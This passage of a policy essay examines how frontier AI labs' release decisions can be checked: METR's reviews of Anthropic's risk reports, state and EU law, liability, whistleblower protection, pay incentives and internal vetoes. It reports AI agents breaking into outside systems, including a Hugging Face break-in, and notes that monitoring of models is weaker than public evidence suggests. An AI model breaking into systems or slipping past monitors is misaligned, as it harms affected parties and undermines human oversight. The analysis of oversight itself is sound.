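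Auditing works much less well for the risk that people lose control of a model. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that it is premature to talk of auditing claims about this risk, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but training may have only taught the models to do well on those tests. Even a fully independent evaluator would have to use her judgment, and Cotra wants labs to publish the evidence so that others can learn to judge it well.

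Anthropic has endorsed a version of the Gujarat reform. Its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June (Anthropic, 2026), warns of "evaluator shopping", in which companies seek out the least demanding evaluator. It suggests that agencies rate evaluators and randomly assign the good ones to developers, particularly when the stakes are high, and that a common industry fund could pay the evaluators. Labs are not yet required to accept such assignments.

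### Who picks the evaluator and edits the report

For now, a lab usually chooses its own evaluators and decides what they can see. METR, the nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face break-in, has also examined Anthropic's models several times. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. The update also said evaluators should own no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally.

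Anthropic gave six METR staff company hardware, office space and access to internal tools, and has no veto over their published risk analysis, according to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. These terms are clearly better than METR's earlier ones, though Anthropic can still remove confidential details.

| METR's work, 2026 | What METR could see | What Anthropic could do to the text |
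|---|---|---|
| September: test of Mythos 5.1 before release | Ten business days with the model, 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview | Review and edit the summary, which METR then approved |
| October: review of Anthropic's case on misalignment | The internal risk report | Block or redact the review, though it did neither |
| November: assessment of how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research | The private risk report and a lot of other internal data | Redact confidential information, which it did extensively |

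METR (2026) includes the September terms in its evaluation summary and notes that the agreement was unpaid. Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still depends on Anthropic for access, much as a Gujarat auditor depended on the plant for work.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. The essay also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that METR works in a research center that hosts some lab staff. An accountant with ties that close to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

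*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports nearly the opposite complaint, with some evaluators attacked for their ties to effective altruism, a movement many of whose members worry about AI catastrophe. A central fund would not satisfy critics who think the evaluators were already alarmed about AI before they began their work. Assigning several evaluators with different backgrounds might satisfy them, if there were enough evaluators to choose from.

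Even an evaluator with no power can make a company examine itself more closely, because people who would prefer not to look for problems have less choice when an outsider is about to look. In July, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 test transcripts and disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into outside systems. While gathering transcripts for METR in August, it found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that the company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. The search might have happened anyway, but METR's request exposed the gap.

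### METR's verdict on Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the company's models posed a low risk of catastrophe. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the report is 186 pages long and that Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". Three METR researchers reviewed the report's section on misalignment (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk as of July.

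The reviewers agreed mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. Limited abilities offer less reassurance about future models, since each new model is likely to be more capable. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the methods would have detected a higher risk.

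They had also read examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, which made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold the examples, because describing what monitors miss could help someone evade them. But the company also benefited from the omission, and only an outsider who had seen both versions could warn readers about it.

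Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on the internal report for their review, so they couldn't check Anthropic's claims against its raw data. Anthropic could have blocked publication, so allowing such criticism to appear unredacted counts in its favor. But this doesn't show whether it would also have allowed a finding that the risk was high.

In November, METR published two further assessments, based on much wider access, of the danger that AI would automate AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in mid-July, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The disagreement is over the kind of close judgment that the team lead had to make.

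When an estimate is a close call, a public statement about it can be true and still leave out the most important doubt. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the report, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

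According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. METR could therefore disclose its conclusions but little of its reasoning. Anthropic's concern is legitimate in a race, but as METR saw more, the public could check less of its conclusions and had to rely more on METR's independence.

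Outside criticism can change a company's account. In a May review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR published an updated review that anticipated Anthropic's changes, and kept the original beside it so readers could see what the criticism had altered. But METR can only persuade Anthropic, whose managers still decide whether to train or release a model.

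### What the law requires

Lawmakers have so far relied mostly on disclosure. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares US state bills with foreign rules and finds that safety frameworks, their publication and risk assessments appear repeatedly. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and New York's RAISE Act is similar. Both place their main duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", a risk it presumes in models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

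| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models | Much the same | Test models, reduce systemic risks, protect models from theft |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
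| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Can the regulator stop a release? | No | No | The European Commission can restrict or recall a model |

Anthropic would take in about $67 billion a year at its third-quarter pace. A $1 million fine would equal about eight minutes of that revenue, while a fine of 3% of annual revenue would be about $2 billion. The American fines may still matter, because a public finding of dishonesty could drive away a lab's customers, but on their own they barely reduce the gain from a lax answer.

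SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It makes an exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The team lead could probably use this exception, since she believed her explanation and had some evidence for it, but a colleague who deleted the 53% run could not. The exception is fair to people who make honest mistakes, but it means the law does little about motivated reasoning unless a court finds the reasoning unreasonable.

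California and New York don't require AI labs to hire independent evaluators. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that both states already require frameworks and reports on new models, and presents outside evaluation as a step beyond that. The EU goes further with a voluntary Code of Practice, whose signatories agree to use outside evaluators in many cases. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that neither the code nor the European Commission's guidelines bind companies or courts, although the Commission plans to base its enforcement on them. The guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, so they would cover events like the Hugging Face break-in.

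A proposed federal framework in the United States would require an evaluation by the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) before each release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that CAISI couldn't block a release, and that developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline. Deadlines seem to have hurried drug reviewers at the FDA, but drug companies still had to wait for approval. Under this plan, a lab could wait for an understaffed agency to miss its deadline. The institute also suggests that, because there are only about five frontier labs, government assessors might be quicker and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

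### Protection for people who report danger

SB 53 bars developers from punishing employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or a violation of the act. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The protection covers only staff whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who finds a danger while building a product may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report lawbreaking.

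Protection also depends on who receives the report. SB 53 protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with the power to investigate, but it doesn't list journalists or outside evaluators. That gap would matter to someone like Tomek Korbak, who says OpenAI dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, an outside evaluator. OpenAI says he and two colleagues broke its policies.

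The RAISE Act has no comparable section, but New York's labor law already protects workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

Congress has considered a broader rule, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025. It would protect employees and contractors who report serious AI dangers, even if those dangers break no law. It would let a court order reinstatement and double back pay, and stop companies from using employment contracts to waive these rights. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 if the current Congress doesn't pass it. Anthropic has proposed similar protection, including a ban on contracts that restrict such reports. Laws like these don't change a manager's bonus, but they make it less risky for someone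 else to challenge the manager's interpretation.

### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the government to have much more power than these laws give it. He set out principles for federal legislation on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Under his proposal, as described in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or begin using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block both commercial releases and internal training. Evaluators would work inside every frontier lab with roughly the same access as employees.

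Amodei also wants a waiting period before a much more capable model can help build its successors, and an industry-wide limit on how fast models improve. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and moved the training of its next model from November to January. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that this wait is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei proposes for the law. The shorter wait makes sense if a lab that waits alone mostly loses ground, as in Gan's model of the race. It also shows roughly how much delay Anthropic will accept without a law.

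This plan would move the decision further from people with a stake in it than any other plan considered here, because an agency could refuse permission to train a model as well as to release it. Since the agency could act before training, its power would also matter for models a lab never sells, such as the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

Critics suspect a different motive. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". The phrase means that an industry, or its largest firms, bends regulation to its own advantage, for example through rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Amodei acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that Anthropic's support for regulation had drawn this accusation before. Karpf pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the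 race it wanted to slow. Limits on the pace of development that bind every company could help the leading one stay ahead.

Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the November essay, according to Parekh, who cites Reuters. The plan evidently didn't frighten investors. But the shares had been unusually volatile that week, so one morning's price is weak evidence of whether investors expected the plan to protect Anthropic from competition.

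Some details fit the accusation poorly, because a firm that wanted only a comfortable regulator would have little reason to ask for them. The June framework would cover only developers that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on research. This would spare most startups, although startups dispute that such revenue limits protect them from the burden, according to Lawfare. Random assignment of evaluators would take away Anthropic's power to choose METR. The framework would also leave companies that follow the federal rules open to lawsuits under state law.

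Amodei's stake in the rules is still a good reason to have someone else write them. He makes a related point himself, that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the plan has been poorly received outside Anthropic. Democrats take control of Congress in January and have promised to make AI a priority, but one scholar told Stanton that he expected the Trump administration to veto any regulation they passed.

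### When a company can't pay for the harm

Liability doesn't require anyone to approve a release. A company that has to pay for the damage it causes others has a financial reason to prevent it. The economist Steven Shavell described the main weakness of liability in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A company can't pay out more than it has, so it ignores any potential damage beyond the value of its assets.

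Suppose a three-week delay costs a lab $200 million and lowers the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster from 0.5% to 0.1%. The delay prevents an expected $4 billion of harm, 20 times what it costs. But a lab that could pay only $30 billion in damages would reduce its expected damages by just $120 million, so it would do better financially by skipping the delay. The delay would pay off for the lab only if it had more than $50 billion to lose.

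Anthropic probably couldn't pay a trillion dollars in damages, even though it was worth about $1.5 trillion when it went public. Most of that value consists of investors' expectations of future profit. A disaster that led to claims that large would likely destroy those expectations, and victims could collect only from what remained.

The $50 billion figure assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for harm however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Waiting would then remove all of the lab's liability, not just the part that corresponds to the lower risk, so the lab would gain financially from waiting if it had at least $40 billion to lose. Shavell showed that negligence therefore gives companies a somewhat stronger incentive to be careful when they can't pay in full. But a court would have to decide what reasonable care was,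 and frontier AI has few settled standards. The court might well accept the team lead's memo as reasonable.

Compulsory insurance could restore some of the lost incentive to wait. In this example, an insurer that priced full coverage at exactly the expected loss would charge $5 billion without the delay and $1 billion with it, so the lab would wait. The insurer would also make its own estimate of the risk. Because it would lose money if that estimate were too low, it could help correct for a developer's wishful thinking. But if the insurer couldn't tell a careful lab from a careless one, it would charge both the same premium, and the lab could have even less reason to wait than it had without insurance.

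No insurer could cover a trillion-dollar loss. American nuclear plants, which must carry insurance and contribute to a common pool after a serious accident, have about $16 billion of combined cover. Each operator may have to pay for the others' accidents, so it also has a reason to care how they run their plants. Frontier labs could form a similar pool, although a lab that inspected its rivals' safety work might also learn their secrets.

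The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts add punitive damages in smaller cases if the same conduct risked a catastrophe too large for anyone to compensate, so that labs pay while they still can. If one trillion-dollar disaster were likely for every thousand minor incidents of some kind, each minor incident would carry an extra $1 billion in damages. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face could then cost a lab a lot even if the direct damage was small. The court would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened, and the two sides' experts would dispute the figure.

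## Inside checks: pay, veto power and ways to report concerns

A lab can change its own procedures without waiting for a court or a legislature. It can decide who takes part in a release decision, how it pays them and what happens to their objections. But the managers who run these procedures usually gain from releases too, and even well-meaning ones can weaken the procedures without noticing.

### Disclosing a conflict

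Disclosure is the cheapest measure. The team lead with the Thursday launch would have to tell her reviewers about her shares, and they could then treat her conclusion with more caution. But *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that disclosure can make advice worse.

In their experiment, students guessed the value of the coins in a jar after seeing it briefly from a distance, and earned more for accurate guesses. Each got advice from another student who had examined the jar closely. Some advisers also earned more when the guess was accurate, while others earned more when it was too high. Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the results for 147 students and six jars worth an average of $18.16:

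| What the adviser gained from | Average advice | Average guess | Guesser's pay per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess, disclosed | $16.48 | $14.21 | $1.64 |
| A high guess, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 | $1.59 |
| A high guess, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 | $1.25 |

In an experiment where advisers helped others guess what a jar was worth, advisers with a hidden conflict of interest recommended figures $3.32 above their own private estimates. When the advice form disclosed the conflict, the recommendations were $7.10 above the advisers' estimates. The advisers may have expected guessers to discount the advice and raised it to compensate, or felt that misleading someone was fair once the form had warned them.

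The last group's average guess looks almost perfect only because the inflated advice offset students' tendency to underestimate the jars. Its members' individual guesses were further off than those of the other groups. They also earned less than guessers who didn't know about the conflict, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Cain found similar effects on earnings in a second experiment, in which 261 people estimated house prices from much better information.

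Disclosure works better when people can avoid the conflict of interest. In *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014), advisers told someone how many dots in a large grid were filled. Advisers who could not avoid a conflict overstated the number by 92 dots on average if they had to disclose it, and by 29 if they didn't. In a second experiment, advisers could choose a pay scheme without the conflict. When the conflict would stay hidden, 63% accepted it, but only 33% did when they would have to disclose it. The people they advised were right 35% of the time with disclosure, compared with 14% without it.

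Nearly everyone who works on a release at Anthropic owns shares, so disclosing that fact changes little. A lab might do better to let the people who judge its safety tests take cash instead of shares, and to tell colleagues which of them did. It could also require managers to disclose any bonus for launching on time. Some would probably rather decline the bonus than disclose it.

Disclosure also does little to expose an honest bias like the team lead's, because the memo contains no lies for a reviewer to find. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying.

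Deck and Tracy write in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* that competition between advisers may protect people better than a disclosure rule. But a lab's safety reviewers can't switch to another launch team. A manager could also satisfy a disclosure rule with a standard sentence at the bottom of every memo. In another of Cain's experiments, 112 students answered factual questions after seeing a suggested answer that was far too high or too low. Neither a vague standard warning about the source nor a specific one significantly reduced the suggested answer's influence.

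### Letting someone else decide

Recusal takes the decision away from the person with the conflict. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, former OpenAI engineer William Saunders proposes a milder rule, that people without a conflict of interest should at least take part in any decision that risks a disaster. He also warns that people who have put a lot of time into building a system and making it safe find it hard to think critically about how it might fail. That concern would also apply to a safety team judging its own safeguards.

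Full recusal would be impractical at a company where almost everyone is a shareholder, since it would exclude nearly all the people who understand the tests. The team lead could instead explain the results and answer questions while someone else, ideally someone who doesn't know the launch date, writes the verdict.

Even one independent reviewer can help a lot. In the earlier example, four reviewers under the same launch pressure missed about 3.7% of fatal flaws. A fifth reviewer who misses 20% of fatal flaws, but whose errors are unrelated to theirs, would cut that share to about 0.7% if she could stop the release.

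That calculation assumes she sees the evidence. A busy manager might choose an outsider she gets on with and send him a two-page summary the night before. He would then be about as poorly informed as Marshall's director was before the Challenger launch. A board committee could instead choose the person and give them the full transcripts.

### Bonuses a lab can take back

Much of the evidence on changing pay comes from banks, where regulators began to restrict bonuses after the 2008 financial crisis. Sakalauskaite and Harris (2022), in *Measuring the effects of bank remuneration rules*, explain the main tools. Deferral delays part of a bonus for several years. Malus lets the bank cancel the deferred part if losses or misconduct come to light before it is paid. Clawback lets the bank reclaim a bonus it has already paid.

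These tools seem to reduce risk-taking somewhat. *Regulation of Compensation and Systemic Risk* (Kleymenova and Tuna, 2021) reports that after the UK introduced a pay code in 2010, risks to the financial system grew less at banks than at other companies, though more of the banks' chief executives chose to leave. In an experiment described in Central Banking's *BoE paper reports ‘lab experiment’ on banker bonuses*, people who shared in an investment's gains but lost nothing when it failed took bigger risks than they would have taken with their own money. Sakalauskaite and Harris report that both malus and a cap on bonuses can curb such risks, but that a cap works less well if people earn more for beating others. Caps may therefore work less well at AI labs, which care a lot about beating others.

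An experiment with loan officers in India may be the most useful study for an AI lab. In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, Cole, Kanz and Klapper had experienced officers judge real loan applications under different pay schemes, producing 14,675 decisions. Officers who earned a commission for each loan they approved accepted more bad loans. They also rated loans as safer than other officers did, by up to 0.3 standard deviations, regardless of the loans' quality. A bank that relied only on these ratings might have mistaken its worst loans for its safest. A bonus for launching a model could distort a lab's safety ratings in the same way.

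Some of the loan officers had to wait three months for their performance pay. The delay reduced the harm from commissions, but it also made officers put 5% to 14% less effort into checking applications. This suggests that a lab should delay rewards for launching but pay rewards for careful testing promptly.

Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2021), in *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements*, warn that employers respond to pay rules by changing whatever the rules don't cover. In their model, a very long delay in pay always backfires, and a moderate delay reliably reduces risk only if staff have lucrative offers elsewhere, as AI researchers do.

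British banks adjusted in 2016, when regulators lengthened the minimum bonus deferral for some senior staff from three years to five or seven. Sakalauskaite and Harris found that these people's total pay rose more than their colleagues' did, and that the share of bonuses that banks deferred beyond the legal minimum nearly halved. That share was already small, and promotions might explain some of the rise in pay. Townsend (2025) reports in *Bank of England loosens rules on banker bonuses* that regulators halved the wait for senior bankers' bonuses to four years in October 2025.

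The UK also abolished its bonus cap in 2023. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Removing Limits on Bankers’ Incentive Pay Affects Bank Risk and Value* (2025) reports no significant rise in British banks' risk of extreme losses afterwards, although their borrowing and exposure to market swings increased. Strict banking rules may have prevented worse effects, and AI labs have no equivalent rules.

Hoffmann and colleagues also argue that bankers take excessive risks mainly because shareholders want them to, so rules about bankers' pay don't address the main cause. Similarly, if an AI lab's leaders want to beat their competitors, they can defer every bonus and still reward speed by promoting whoever launches fastest.

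Clawbacks do little to deter people from risking rare disasters. Suppose a team lead gets $200,000 for launching on time, but must return it if a serious failure comes to light within three years. If hurrying adds 2 percentage points to the chance of such a failure, the clawback costs her an expected $4,000. If she thinks the model is harmless, she expects it to cost her nothing. The clawback also gives her a reason to describe a later failure as minor. A lab would avoid these problems by not offering the bonus at all.

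### Paying for safety

Rewarding safety directly can also go wrong. In March 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers and injured 180. The refinery had tied bonuses to low injury rates, and an independent panel later found that workers feared reprisals for reporting dangerous conditions. *Better OSHA Guidance Needed on Safety Incentive Programs* (2012), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, uses this case to distinguish bonuses for low injury rates from bonuses for safe behavior, such as pointing out a hazard. The GAO estimated that 22% of American manufacturers offered the first kind and 14% the second.

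GAO found two studies that tested whether bonuses for low injury rates discourage people from reporting injuries, and neither saw an effect. Many experts told GAO that the bonuses do discourage reporting, which is plausible, but punishment may matter more. Verisk's *Implementing the Right Workplace Safety Incentive Program* quotes a study of apprentice carpenters in which reporting was 50% less common where employers disciplined injured workers, while safety bonuses had little connection with reporting.

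A bonus for "no incidents" would be an especially bad idea at an AI lab, because incidents there can be easier to hide than a broken arm. If an agent briefly reached the internet, the only trace might be in a log that one team reads. WorldatWork, an association for pay specialists, describes chemical companies that base safety pay on audit results and the control of dangerous processes instead of accident counts. A lab could similarly reward people whose safety tests gave the same result when another team repeated them. It would have to keep checking the quality of the tests, or staff could earn the reward by running many easy ones.

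### Criteria fixed before the results

The team lead chose how to interpret her two scores after she saw them. If a model's true score is exactly at the threshold, each run has about an even chance of falling below it, so someone who can pick the best of three runs will get a reassuring score about seven times out of eight. A lab can prevent this by deciding in advance how many runs to do, which tools to use, how to treat leaked solutions and how to combine the scores.

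It also has to specify in advance what happens if the result is unclear. Suppose the hacking test has 100 tasks, so scores of 46% and 53% mean 99 successes in 200 attempts. If the attempts are independent, the true rate could plausibly be between 43% and 56%. A rule that requires safeguards only when a model is clearly above 50% would not require them for this model. A stricter rule, allowing release only when a model is clearly below 50%, would block this model and any other that averaged more than about 43%. OpenAI's "cannot rule out" standard for Astra is of the stricter kind.

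Saunders wants decisions that put other people at risk to meet a much higher standard, with overwhelming evidence of a net benefit. He suggests that benefits ten times as large as the costs might be enough. In his ranking of evidence for safety, a widely accepted safety argument backed by tests is near the top, and a general feeling that the model seems fine is at the bottom. Where a catastrophe is possible, he considers it unacceptable for the developers of a model that has proved dangerous to block only the specific behavior they saw, because they can't know how many similar problems remain. OpenAI's restart after two days of repairs in July 2026 looks a lot like that case.

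The tenfold margin is hard to apply. In the break-even example, an impartial developer would accept a 0.02% added risk of disaster, and a tenfold margin would lower that limit to 0.002%, or one in 50,000. No current test could show that the risk is that low. A lab that took the rule seriously might never release anything very capable, while a less scrupulous lab would just produce an estimate that met the limit. Even Saunders's example of overwhelming evidence is questionable. He cites the calculation that the first atomic bomb wouldn't ignite the atmosphere, but a commenter replies that Enrico Fermi and others kept rechecking it until the day of the test.

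His ranking is easier to use than his ratio, because a lab can decide in advance what kind of evidence each release needs. Staff also find it easier to argue for a strict rule before it blocks anything. Saunders recalls that the first draft of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework didn't specify whether the company would release a model it knew to be at the Critical level. One senior executive wanted to keep that option. Saunders and several colleagues objected, and OpenAI added a commitment not to release such a model unless it could lower the risk.

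A manager can still get around criteria like these by finding a flaw in the test after she sees a result she dislikes. The flaw may be real, as the leaked solutions were, so it would be a mistake to ban all changes to the criteria. But the team lead mainly looked for reasons why the score might be too high. A lab could require anyone who changes the criteria to look equally hard for reasons why the score might be too low, and have someone with no stake in the launch approve the change.

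### Objections and vetoes

A lab could also require a written answer to every serious objection before a release. Leon Ray's warnings about the shuttle's joints apparently got no reply, and OpenAI's executives reportedly answered two employees' worries about monitoring by citing the release schedule. A useful rule would require the answer to address how likely and how severe the harm would be. It would also require the lab to send the objection, in the objector's own words, to whoever makes the final decision.

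Nobody seems to have tested this in a company. The closest evidence is the experiment in which listing the weaknesses of their own case made negotiators much less biased. A manager under pressure could privately persuade colleagues not to write objections, or answer each one politely without addressing it. The objector should therefore be able to record whether the answer dealt with the problem.

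Someone needs the power to stop a release. Saunders was uncomfortable that OpenAI's chief executive could overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and still can. He adds that the company could have fired a member of the group who dissented, then used its exit agreements at the time to press them not to discuss the dispute with the public or the government. OpenAI has since dropped those terms, but a veto offers little protection if the person whose decision is blocked can replace whoever blocked it.

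A safety team with a veto has its own bias. It gets the blame for a disaster and little credit for a useful model, so it may delay releases too much. This is a good reason to allow appeals, as long as they go to directors who don't gain from the launch. Product managers can weaken a veto without overruling it, by giving the safety team too few staff or sending it the model two days before the launch. A rule against releasing any model the team hasn't had time to test could counter this.

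### Reports that don't hurt the reporter

All these measures depend on someone hearing about the problem. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia on its way into Washington, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain after misunderstanding the approach in the same way. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA.

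Two years later, the FAA and NASA started the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send reports of mistakes and near misses to NASA, which can't punish them and removes their names before sharing what it learns. The FAA doesn't use the reports to build cases, except for accidents and crimes. It also usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, so reporting an honest mistake protects a pilot's career. The system can reveal a hazard but can't measure how common it is, because nobody knows how many people stay silent.

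A similar system could have helped OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in, when separate groups of staff had each seen part of the problem. It would cover the team lead if she reported that she had misread a score, but not the colleague who deleted the 53% run. Sharing reports between labs would be harder than in aviation. With so few frontier labs, removing the names wouldn't hide which company a report came from, and the details might help its rivals.

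Managers may also mistake a low number of reports for a good sign. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, studied nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 American companies. Companies that used their systems more had 6.9% fewer lawsuits over three years and 20.4% lower settlements, according to NAVEX's *Whistleblowers Are a Sign of Healthy Companies*. NAVEX, which sells such systems, adds that many executives aim for zero reports, which they can achieve by not telling staff the system exists.

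The link between more internal reports and fewer lawsuits doesn't prove that reporting prevents lawsuits, because well-run companies may have both more reports and fewer scandals. Internal Auditor's *Whistleblower Hotlines* quotes Stubben and Welch's finding that fast-growing companies and those with weak controls use their reporting systems less. At a lab growing as fast as OpenAI, few hotline reports would therefore be weak evidence that little is wrong.

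When companies hide something serious, employees are often the ones who expose it. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, traced who first revealed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, auditors 10% and the US Securities and Exchange Commission 7%. Employees learn about wrongdoing through their normal work, while outsiders have to search for it.

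Of the employees who spoke up and gave their names, 82% said that their employer had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties as a result. Many said they wouldn't do it again. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the legal protection Congress introduced in 2002 led more employees to come forward.

Money seemed to encourage employees to expose fraud. People who expose fraud against the US government can receive 15% to 30% of the money recovered, and such cases are most common in healthcare. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds there, compared with 14% in other industries. Clear responsibility may also help. After a new standard in 2002 made auditors more responsible for detecting fraud, the share of frauds they exposed rose from 6% to 24%.

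These cases involved alleged deception that someone eventually caught, so we may learn little from them about honest misjudgments. A tester who thinks the team lead is wrong has no fraud to report and no money for anyone to recover. Her lab could still pay her for raising the problem and make one named person responsible for following it up. But three safety researchers said OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026 had frightened their colleagues, so a small reward might not persuade many people to speak up.

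### What ten people could do

Some labs may adopt few of these measures or none. In *Ten people on the inside*, Buck Shlegeris imagines a company that mostly doesn't worry about misaligned AI but has ten employees who do, with about 3% of its computing power. They can't delay a launch, and their only leverage is that letting them work is easier for the company than firing them. Their measures therefore have to take few resources and not slow anyone else down. He suggests that they collect evidence of danger, build safeguards that their own team can run, and research how to make models trustworthy. Outside researchers could help by developing methods that a team that small could use.

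In the discussion below the essay, a commenter who draws on experience at Google objects that almost everything useful affects other people's work, but later makes an exception for checking records of how staff use models after the fact. The commenter also thinks 3% is too generous. Ten people in a company of 1,000 are 1% of the staff, and they would probably get less than their share, perhaps 0.3%, because the company values their work less. Others warn that secrecy between teams could keep the ten from seeing the riskiest work, or that the company could decide such people cause trouble and stop hiring them.

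Much would depend on who the ten are. Shlegeris agrees that some would need unusual energy and political skill. He also usually advises worried staff to stay at a company with very few safety people, though he admits this can be unpleasant.

OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds 20% to computing needs. At that rate, the ten could use 3% of a company's computing power to monitor models that use about 15% of it, or 0.3% to monitor models that use about 1.5%. They would have to choose the runs most likely to go wrong, and a sensible place to start would be a hacking test with the safeguards switched off, like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in.
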